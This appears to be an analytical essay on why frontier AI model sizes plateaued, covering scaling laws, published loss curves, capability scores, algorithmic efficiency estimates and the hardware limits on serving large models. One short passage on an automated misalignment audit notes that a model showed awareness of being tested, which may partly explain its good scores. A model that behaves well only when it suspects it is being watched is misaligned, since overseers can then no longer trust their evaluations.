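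GPT-3 was also held back less by its size than by its amount of training text. The published formula gives a loss penalty of 0.25 for its 0.3 trillion training tokens, four times the 0.06 penalty for its size, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would have lowered the loss by only 0.06. With the corrected constants, the data penalty is 0.13, about twice the size penalty. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers divide it evenly between size and text, the size penalty falls by 24% a year and the data penalty by 20%. Because these percentages stay constant while the penalties shrink, the loss falls by a smaller amount each year even if the law holds.

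### What a small fall in loss is worth

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, then average over the whole text. A loss of 0.904, OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o on its own test set, corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.904, or 40.5%. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 corresponds to 41.6%.

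A gain of one percentage point per token compounds over a passage. Over 100 average tokens, GPT-4.5 assigns the actual text about 16 times the probability that GPT-4o does.

Something similar happens when a model carries out a long task. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and halving the error rate raises that to 61%. On a five-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 95% to 98%. So the same reduction in loss can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what people use the model for and how close it already was to succeeding.

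No formula gives the loss at which a particular skill will appear. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI found that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. That expectation is an extrapolation from one company's models, which by then also had better reasoning training. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

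### Larger and smaller models of the same family

Comparing models that one developer built at the same time with similar methods shows the effect of size most directly. Epoch AI scores several generations of Meta's dense models on its capabilities index.

| Models compared | Increase in size | Gain in score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 to 65 billion | 9.3-fold | 17.5 | 18 |
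| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion | 10-fold | 19.2 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 8.8-fold | 9.6 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 5.8-fold | 2.7 | 3 |

The larger model scored higher in every comparison, but the gain was much smaller in 2024 than in 2023, partly because Meta's small models had improved. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scores 21 points above the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a model of nearly the same size that Meta trained on far less text. The last row is the least certain, since the margin of error for the 405-billion-parameter model runs from 115 to 131. Even so, a developer in 2024 might reasonably have doubted that a model six times as large was worth running.

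### The reports of late 2024 and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left earlier that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Altman denied on social media that progress had hit a wall.

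The reports relied largely on unnamed employees, and outsiders had no loss figures to check them against. Diminishing returns would produce a smaller improvement than last time even if the scaling law held, so such a result can't show that the law failed. Trouble with the training run, which OpenAI had to spread over several clusters of chips, could also explain the smaller improvement.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It cost $150 per million output tokens, fifteen times as much as GPT-4o. Fortune's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025) describes OpenAI as trying to lower expectations. Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks", and OpenAI wrote that it was not a frontier model. The company instead emphasised that testers found the model more emotionally intelligent and that it invented facts less often.

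Epoch AI's scores help explain the cool reception.

| Model | Released | Extended reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o, November version | November 2024 | no | 129.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | no | 135.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | no | 137.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | yes | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | yes | 141.6 |
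| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.3 |

Among the models in the table without extended reasoning, GPT-4.5 was the best when it came out, but several reasoning models already outperformed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out three days earlier. Less than two months after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which matched it at a far lower price.

GPT-4.5 scores 11 points above the original GPT-4, which scored 7 points above GPT-3.5. The margins of error are too wide to say that the later gain was larger, but there is little reason to think it was much smaller. By then, however, OpenAI had another way to improve its models. Reasoning training produced a gain of about 12 points between GPT-4o and o1, without a better pretrained model. Better pretraining gave GPT-4.5 a gain of 7 points over GPT-4o, and users had to pay fifteen times as much per token.

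### The published loss curves

The figures that could test the 2024 reports came out in November 2026, when Pachocki released OpenAI's losses, partly to propose that developers agree on limits based on loss. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's losses. The table gives some of OpenAI's losses, as overfeed.news and 机器之心 report them, with the typical probability each one implies for the correct token.

| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | Probability of correct token |
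|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

OpenAI's curve bends toward faster progress. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it, leaving out the unreleased model, and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The later rate is about seven times the earlier one, but this ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. The earlier rate is an average over an uneven period, since most of the fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

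Anthropic's curve bends less. 机器之心 lists these points, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index where the article gives them.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
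| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

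Neither curve appears to be levelling off. A limit on what pretraining can achieve cannot explain the disappointment of 2024, because OpenAI went from about 0.90 to 0.73. Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and was only less exciting than reasoning.

The curves can't confirm the scaling laws either, because the companies plotted loss against time rather than model size, data or compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the x-axis.

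By a rough estimate, GPT-4.5 may have improved less than a scaling law would predict, as the reports of 2024 implied. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 and OpenAI later reached 0.732, so at least 0.172 of the loss was avoidable. GPT-4.5 removed 0.028, or at most 16% of the avoidable loss. With Chinchilla's published exponents, a 16% reduction takes only about three times the compute if a developer increases model size and training text evenly. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used, but the fifteenfold price increase suggests that it used more than three times as much. The exponents come from DeepMind's data and methods, however, and could be different for the code that OpenAI tests on.

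### What caused the bend in 2026

Larger models are one possible explanation for the faster fall in loss. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then finished a larger model code-named Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company had solved its problems and had plenty of unused computing power, so it could then do several larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, which is consistent with the five or six months that gw infers between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw presents this as the explanation that others should have to beat, not as certain.

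If gw is right, the bend shows the combined effect of larger runs and two years of better methods, and the published losses are not enough to separate the two. A larger share of code in the training text may also have contributed, because OpenAI's test set comes from its own codebase. Raschka mentions that share as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. A developer who increased it would lower the loss on a codebase without making the model larger.

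The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the test set is small. Since GPT-4o, OpenAI has used longer tokens, which tend to be harder to predict. If it didn't correct for this, the chart understates the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says developers can raise a model's measured loss without making the finished model worse, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining.

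### Where loss and ability part

Differences in ability don't always match differences in loss, on Epoch AI's public index as well as Anthropic's internal one. On Epoch's index, GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 and o3 scores 146.8, although GPT-4.5 has the lower loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss but score 130.0, 134.1 and 141.6.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do but no upper limit, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Reasoning training can add a great deal to what a model with a given loss can do, but that does not mean a lower loss is useless. Testing whether a lower loss helps requires comparing models that have different losses but the same later training.

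Anthropic's figures allow one such comparison, between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which went into post-training in the same batch. Fable has the larger and stronger pretrained model. Its loss is 0.006 lower and its ability score is 2.0 points higher. Epoch AI has measured gains of 14 points a year for the best models, so the difference equals less than two months of progress. The gain is real, but a customer might not pay much extra for it.

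Size may also help in ways that a capability index doesn't measure. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the larger models in that batch did better: Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which may partly explain its good behaviour.

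Open-weight models allow a wider comparison, because anyone can measure their loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that the scores of reasoning models with the same pretrained loss rose over time 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The estimate changed little whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. Roughly half of the progress therefore came without any improvement in loss, while the other half accompanied lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models.

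### Faster progress while reported sizes were flat

Reported model sizes hardly rose between 2023 and 2025, yet models' abilities improved faster than before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising faster in April 2024, growing almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. METR's measure of how long a task models can complete also began rising 40% faster in October 2024.

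Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, each time using only the earlier data and checking how well the curve predicted later models. Progress had accelerated on three of the four: the capabilities index, METR's task lengths and a combined mathematics score. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the progress best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

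The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. It is also unclear why the change in the index came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but the data may be too sparse to date the change that closely.

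The speed-up also happened at different times at different companies. In a December 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled their pace only in late 2025, perhaps because the company adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Epoch AI's scores fit this. The best Claude model's score rose about 14 points a year from July 2023 to February 2025 and 11 a year over the following nine months. The scores of OpenAI's main models rose from 125.8 to 128.3 in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then to 150.0 with GPT-5 15 months later.

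### How fast training compute really grew

The puzzle is often described as model size staying flat while training compute grew fivefold a year. The fivefold figure fits the period up to GPT-4 fairly well. Training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵.

Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic has disclosed since. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 onwards would bring training compute to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, nearly forty times the limit that most of that year's Claude models stayed below. From GPT-4 to those models, compute grew by at most about 70% a year. Epoch AI's trend follows the largest runs by any developer, and some of those may have been far larger than Anthropic's. But outsiders had to estimate the compute of most closed models, and Anthropic says their estimates for Claude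 were too high.

So compute may have grown much more slowly after GPT-4 than the usual figure suggests, at least for some of the best models. If so, it is less surprising that model sizes stayed flat, and better methods, including reasoning training, account for more of the progress.

### Two readings of the same period

One reading of these years is that size came to matter less. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, a score of 139.8, slightly above GPT-4.5's 137.2. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scores 116.6, while PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scores 114.6. The margins of error overlap in both cases, but even a tie is remarkable given the differences in size. If this reading is right, a developer who had kept building larger models would mostly have wasted money.

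The other reading is that size mattered as much as ever, and reasoning training hid the effect of pausing its growth. The best evidence is OpenAI's scores from before reasoning training. In the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, loss hardly changed and the score rose by only 2.5 points. GPT-4o was probably smaller and cheaper, so OpenAI could probably have achieved more, but the small gain suggests how slow progress might have been without reasoning training. Larger models also scored higher when all had reasoning training. GPT-5 scores 150.0, its mini version 144.2 and nano 139.8. Comparing these three comes much closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing GPT-5 nano with GPT-4.5, which differ in both size and training method.

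The GPT-5 family makes the second reading more convincing, though the first is right that a company with limited chips in 2024 could gain more from reasoning training than from a larger model. The company would have gained still more from doing both.

Events in 2026 should help decide between them. If a pause in pretraining had been holding ability back, the steep fall in OpenAI's loss should have made its models improve faster. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break in trend at that point. Epoch AI's listed scores rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and at about the same rate from then to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. However, that series ends just as the loss began to fall quickly.

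METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ both in their pretraining and in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models. Gains in using long answers could have kept the index rising while loss was flat, and gains in pretraining could have kept it rising at the same rate as the others slowed. The index would look the same if lower loss had become less useful, so its steady rise can't settle the question. Comparing a large and a small model with published sizes and identical reasoning training would be a better test, but no leading developer has released such a pair at the scale of the 2026 frontier.

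## Whether gains in training efficiency have weakened

The slowdown may also have happened because training efficiency began to improve more slowly, making larger models cost more than developers would pay. It is hard to find anyone who makes this argument in full. Omdia, the firm behind the 5% estimate, attributes the slowdown to agents and smaller models, and cites better efficiency as a reason for weaker chip demand. The closest support comes from researchers who think reported efficiency gains were exaggerated or depended on ever larger training runs. Most measurements since 2024 suggest that efficiency has improved at least as fast as before.

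### What makes a larger model affordable

The cost of training a model of a given size depends on how many operations a dollar buys and on utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity that training actually uses:

training cost ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens / (operations per dollar at full capacity × utilisation)

This formula does not include algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. Cleaner data or a better training method produces a better model for the same money, but a dense model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens still takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The main exception is the mixture of experts, which lets total parameters grow without more operations per token. If algorithmic progress slowed, a large dense model would cost no more to train, but a small one would be less able to replace it.

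Improvements in chips account for little of the growth in model size or of its slowdown. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that operations per dollar rise about 30% a year. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training cost grows with the square of model size, so a fixed budget can train a model with about 14% more active parameters each year. Even if chips had previously improved by 40% a year, this growth would have slowed only from 18% to 14% a year, a small change compared with the hundredfold growth in model size between 2019 and 2021.

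Utilisation cannot exceed 100% of a chip's capacity, so a developer that already uses half can at most double its output. Even holding utilisation steady takes work, because adding chips to a training run increases the time lost to communication between them. The essay's example of a large gain is FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention that made some training setups three times as fast, but developers cannot repeat such gains indefinitely on the same chips.

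The essay also uses nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, to show how these savings combine. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay's author suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper operations | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
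| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Only the total and the hardware factor come from published figures, and the rest is a guess. Excluding the effect of cheaper chips, the saving is about 100-fold, or a little under twofold a year. GPT-2 trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat trained on carefully selected educational text, so it is plausible that the change in data contributed a lot to the saving.

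### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the standard estimate in 2024. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a saving of 2.8-fold each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might cut the total saving by about a factor of ten, leaving roughly a twofold saving each year.

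Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used finished models and their test scores instead. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models into a single ability score, the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, and described that score with a simple formula:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Meta trained the models within each LLaMA generation in the same way at different sizes, so b should be constant within a generation, and the slope of ability against log compute gives k. Across three generations, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to dividing the compute needed for the same ability by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

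The margin of error runs from no saving to a 50-fold saving a year. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which describes how much compute helps, because if compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the improvement. The first LLaMA generation gives a fivefold saving and the second a fourfold saving, while Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold saving. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less.

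*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the research institute MIRI, gives an even higher estimate. It measures how quickly later models reduce the compute needed to match an earlier model's score. For each score, the author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. The median reduction in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

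A critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used unusually large amounts of compute to reach their scores. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. A more serious problem is that the rates for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The author forecast a 20-fold saving over the next year, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

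| Estimate | Models | Performance held constant | Saving in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | language prediction | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | leading models up to 2025 | combined test scores | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | test scores reached earlier | 16- to 60-fold |

The figures in the table measure different things, so their rise from top to bottom doesn't show that progress sped up. The first covers only pretraining, while the other two also cover post-training, including reasoning training. MIRI's estimate measures catching up with existing models, which is easier than setting a new record because developers can distil those models. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which none of these estimates includes.

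Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic savings had reached about fourfold a year, up from the 1.68-fold his team estimated in 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that his figure probably counts some hardware gains twice. If a company buys more chips, utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%, Amodei might count a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although an outsider would see only growth in compute. The essay estimates total gains in the core learning algorithm since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction.

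### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold saving. They changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as its optimizer or the way it records the order of tokens, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the main kind of recurrent network before the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

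They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. At an easy target for loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and at a harder one 29 times less. They extended the two curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, and added an estimate from other studies for mixtures of experts:

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
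| From the 2020 scaling law to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes covered | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as training runs grow. The total equals a saving of about 2.1-fold a year. Over the whole period, it falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, and better data and many small improvements might explain the gap.

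The yearly gain in efficiency depends on the baseline used to measure it. If a developer adopts the transformer in 2018 and then only increases compute, its models become more efficient every year relative to an LSTM given the same compute, even without new inventions, but they don't improve relative to the 2018 transformer. In one of the study's projections, the efficiency of the same series of models rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to dense transformers.

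If most efficiency gains work like this, they would shrink once compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues warn that regulation or limits on energy or chips could therefore slow algorithmic progress. This reverses cause and effect in the claim about model size, because slower growth in training runs would weaken efficiency gains.

Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation and depends on small differences in slope. They also ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more for recent progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2 with improvements in open datasets over roughly the same years. Taken at face value, their result means that most pretraining progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data, though they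 call that reading naive.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, says he thinks dependence on scale distorts companies' own measurements only a little. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match that model, so the new methods reduce the compute needed 3.3-fold. At the 10²⁵ FLOP the company used the previous year, they might reduce it 2.5-fold. Most of the gain remains because the company compares methods a year apart, while Gundlach and colleagues compare methods many years apart.

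Efficiency gains also depend on compute because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this dependence in its forecasts, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. But a company can use more of its chips for experiments while its largest training run stays the same size, so it can stop building larger models without losing this source of efficiency gains.

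### Whether the gains slowed after 2021

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of leading models rose by 0.352 a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, it added 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to ability each year. By this rough estimate, better methods added the remaining 0.08 a year before April 2024 and 0.42 a year afterwards, equivalent to cutting the compute needed by factors of 1.6 and 12 a year.

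The earlier rate is the best evidence that gains in training efficiency have weakened. It is well below the 2.8-fold average for 2012 to 2023, and it covers part of the period in which model growth slowed. But it is very uncertain. With the highest and lowest values of k from the LLaMA models, it becomes 1.2-fold or 3.8-fold, and 3.8-fold would not be a slowdown. The later rate is higher with either value, at 6-fold or 62-fold.

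Much of the later increase may have come from the move to reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this move was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute. A 12-fold yearly saving compounds to about 28-fold over the 16 months from April 2024 to GPT-5. Without the factor of ten, the saving falls to 2.8-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. By this estimate, progress apart from reasoning continued at close to its long-run pace.

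Evidence from 2026 suggests that gains have been strong since then. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. IT之家 reports a similar statement by Sam McCandlish, who expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) describes this progress as greater ability from the same compute or less. McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its experience may not be typical. Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but its compute figures support Kaplan and McCandlish's claim about algorithms. Most of its 2026 models are far more capable than GPT-4 but used less than five times its estimated training compute.

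According to AP (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR considered much of that evidence open to several interpretations. Tenobrus, a METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks compute efficiency is a very large part of the acceleration.

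These gains still needed a lot of compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. With the same labour, doubling the pace would take about 4.7 times as much compute. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's own contribution to research, but Tadepalli puts that share below half after accounting for the growth in research compute.

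Weaker gains in training efficiency are therefore a poor explanation for the slowdown in model size growth. Gains may have been smaller than usual between 2022 and early 2024, but there is little evidence for this, and smaller algorithmic gains would not have made large models cost more to train. Gains recovered in 2024, yet the largest published model sizes hardly rose until 2026.

### How efficiency gains can keep models small

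Rapid efficiency gains can give developers a reason not to build larger models. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold in a year, and the best model size grows with the square root of compute, a model trained a year later can be just as capable and about 2.4 times smaller. A company planning a very large model therefore risks a competitor soon matching it with a much cheaper one.

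DeepSeek-V3 took far fewer chip-hours to train than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives its final training run as 2.8 million hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, at a time when export controls limited DeepSeek's access to better ones. GPT-4's training run reportedly took 54 to 60 million hours on older, slower chips. V3 is also little more than a third of GPT-4's leaked size, and R1, the reasoning model built on V3, scores well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

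Some efficiency gains make larger models the better choice instead. If better data selection made each training token as useful as two, a model would need less text, and a developer could use more of its budget for size. By Chinchilla's formula, the best size for a fixed budget would rise by about 40%. The effect of efficiency on size therefore depends partly on whether a developer wants a fixed level of ability at the lowest cost or the best model its budget allows.

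In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed a "densing law" that describes the gains per parameter instead of per unit of compute. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its test scores, divided by the model's actual parameter count. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 40-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4. Across 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, matching a 100-billion-parameter reference model would take about 8 billion parameters after one year and 0.65 billion after two.

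Figures from Stanford's AI Index seem to confirm this pace, but they start from the wrong model. According to Scientific American, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad exam test, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion by 2024, a 142-fold reduction, or a halving every 3.4 months. However, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% in 2022 with only 70 billion parameters. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is 18-fold, or a halving about every six months. This is still very fast, and it helps explain why customers and developers could do so much with small models.

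The law fails on Li's test of obscure facts, whose results cover 96 open-weight models with known release dates. If density doubled every 3.3 months on these questions too, scores for models of a fixed size should rise by about 1.2 percentage points a month. They instead fell by 0.1 points a month (95% range from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.1). The two researchers who found errors in Li's size estimates confirmed this result, and it held when they allowed for differences between developers and corrected the scoring.

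Better training can therefore make a small model reason as well as an older, larger one, but developers still have to add parameters if they want the model to store more rare facts.

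## How chips and data limit model size

A developer needs enough text to train a larger model well, and chips that can run the finished model quickly. Until 2025, many companies ran their models on eight-chip servers, which had too little memory to run models much larger than a trillion parameters at high speed. Newer racks have more than twenty times as much memory, which has eased that limit. Text may become the next limit, but unlike a shortage of memory, a shortage of text can push developers towards larger models.

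### Why serving a model takes so much memory

GPUs keep a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and is much faster than ordinary computer memory. Each reading of the parameters can serve many users, but the GPUs also have to read a separate KV cache for every conversation. This cache holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in that conversation, so users can't share the reading of it.

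A model's parameters and caches have to fit in the same memory. Nesov estimates that a 10-trillion-parameter model needs a 115-gigabyte cache for a conversation of 500,000 tokens. Half the memory of a GB300 rack, one of NVIDIA's newer systems, can hold the caches for about 90 such conversations.

Providers tend to start a new pass through the model about every 20 milliseconds, and each pass gives every user in the group one more token. Reiner Pope, head of the chip start-up MatX, explained this timing in a 2026 lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in MatX. On many generations of chips, reading the whole memory takes about 20 milliseconds. NVIDIA's Rubin chip, for example, has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads about 20 terabytes per second, so a full read takes about 14 milliseconds.

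A GPU can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one parameter, so a provider running a dense model needs to serve about 300 users at once to keep the processors busy. In a mixture of experts with a sparsity of 8, each token uses an eighth of the parameters, so the provider needs about 2,400 users at once, or 9,000 at a sparsity of 30. Pope said that serving users without grouping them could cost a thousand times as much. Very sparse models therefore suit companies with a lot of traffic and enough memory to hold thousands of users' caches.

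### Why adding machines does not add speed

An H100 server, the standard system of 2023, connects eight GPUs with fast links, while a GB200 rack connects 72. Links between racks are about eight times slower.

The slow links between racks matter most for mixture-of-experts models. Providers put different experts on different GPUs, so every layer sends tokens back and forth between those GPUs. If one layer's experts are spread over two racks, about half of this traffic must use the slow links, which delays everything else.

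Providers can avoid this by giving each rack a different set of layers, an arrangement called a pipeline. The first rack processes a token through the early layers and passes the result to the next rack, so little data crosses the slow links. The 72 GPUs inside a rack all read their shares of the parameters at once, but the racks work on each token in turn. Four full racks hold four times as many parameters as one, but a token has to wait four times as long for them to be read. Pope expects each move between racks to add a few more milliseconds, though he said his estimate could be off by a factor of ten.

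Chip limits affect pretraining less than serving, because no user is waiting for the next token and developers can split the model across a long pipeline of chips. They do affect reinforcement learning, because the model has to write long answers during training, so a model that is slow to serve is also slow to train for reasoning.

### Nesov's calculation

Nesov used these constraints to calculate a limit on total parameters. He assumed that users want 80 tokens per second and that a model drafts and confirms three tokens per pass, so each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. He gave half the memory to parameters and half to caches.

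Suppose reading one system's full memory takes T milliseconds and the pipeline has N systems. A token waits for the parameters in all N systems, which takes N × T/2. It also waits for caches, but each system reads only the caches of the users it is serving at that moment, so the cache reading adds up to T/2 over the whole pipeline. The condition is:

(N + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

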